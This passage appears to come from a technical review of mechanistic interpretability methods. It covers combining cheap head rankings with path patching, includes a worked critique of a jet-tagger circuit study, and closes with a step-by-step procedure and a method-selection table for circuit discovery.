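Researchers can combine the two approaches by ranking everything with a method that needs little compute, then patching only the strongest candidates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this for IOI in BLOOM-560M. They traced information flow routes, used path patching to identify the circuit in each language, and then used Wang and colleagues' tests to check what its heads did. The heads' functions closely matched those in GPT-2 small. Path patching used contrasting prompts, so it could separate the IOI heads from heads that are active on most text.

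Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same plan to a small transformer that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collider, came from a top quark. Its main layers have only 16 attention heads, so we can see exactly what the shortcut left out.

They first set each head to zero and measured how much the model's confidence fell on 5,000 top-quark jets. The resulting ranking was consistent across five separately trained copies of the model. They kept the top six heads and measured the 11 possible paths between them in one copy. The strongest effects were from one first-layer head on three second-layer heads and one last-layer head. The three second-layer heads also affected the last-layer head, but less.

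With the other ten heads set to zero, these six kept 97.3% of the full model's performance on a standard measure of classification accuracy. Of 200 random groups of six heads, 8 did at least as well, and some others did nearly as well.

The 16 heads have 96 possible connections between different layers, so the ranking reduced the number of paths to measure by almost 90%. But six of the ten discarded heads had statistically significant effects when removed. Rai and Ganguly never patched the discarded heads, so the circuit's neat structure describes only the six heads they selected. In a model this small, they could have tested all 96 connections.

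The result also shows why a ranking that takes little compute can't make up for a poor contrast. To measure each head's direct effect, Rai and Ganguly replaced the particles in each jet with those from another jet. This should have lowered the model's average top-quark score, but the score rose slightly, from 0.021 to 0.089. They then divided each head's effect by this small change, which had the wrong sign. The strongest head's reported effect of +4.25 therefore means that restoring its original output lowered the top-quark score. A second way of corrupting the jets gave the same pattern of signs, but the roles Rai and Ganguly assigned to the heads based on those signs remain uncertain. The 11 path measurements don't have this problem, because they measure changes in the heads' outputs directly.

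A fast ranking can also provide a starting point for a slower search. Mondorf and colleagues initialised edge pruning with scores from integrated gradients, then used the pruning to refine them. On IOI in GPT-2, this raised the CPR from 1.85 to 2.37, while the CMD stayed at 0.03. On Qwen-2.5, the CPR rose only from 1.63 to 1.71 on IOI and stayed at 1.16 on the multiple-choice task. With this approach, the slower method can bring back edges that the fast one ranked too low, which isn't possible when only the edges that survive the fast ranking are patched.

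For a new behaviour in a model like GPT-2 small, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Rank all heads and MLP blocks.** Use RelP or integrated gradients with a suitable contrast, and keep about 30. Include components with large direct effects on the output, even if their total scores are low.
2. **Patch the connections between them.** With the embedding and the logits, 30 components have at most 496 connections, compared with 11,611 in the whole model.
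3. **Ablate everything else together.** If the behaviour changes substantially, the ranking has missed something important.
4. **Patch a random sample of the discarded edges.** This gives an estimate of how many important edges the ranking missed.

The last step can catch a ranking that is badly wrong, but it can't rule out that the ranking missed a few important edges. If we test 100 discarded edges at random and find no important ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the discarded edges are important. With about 11,100 discarded edges, more than 300 could still be important. The joint ablation in step 3 is a better check for missed edges, although it can miss those whose effects cancel out.

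### Choosing a method for the question

The best choice depends mainly on whether there is a natural contrast and whether the answer needs to cover the whole model.

| Question | Where to start | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model use on this one prompt? | Information flow routes, or an attribution graph if transcoders exist | Compare with unrelated prompts to remove generic components, then ablate the rest |
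| Why this answer and not another? | Attribution patching with integrated gradients on a matched pair | Activation patching of the highest-scoring components |
| Why did a head attend to this token? | ACC++ | Remove the signals and measure the attention weight |
| What does an important MLP block compute? | A transcoder trace or neuron scores | Change the features or neurons in the original model |
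| Which of several routes carries the effect? | IPE in a small model | Path patching |
| Does anything else in the model matter? | Edge activation patching or ACDC, if the model is small enough | Ablate the discarded edges in groups |

In a large model, it is hard to show that nothing outside the circuit matters. Testing every edge takes too long, and estimating each edge's effect with gradients doesn't rule any of them out. The practical option is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once and limit the claim to the prompts and replacement values used in that test.
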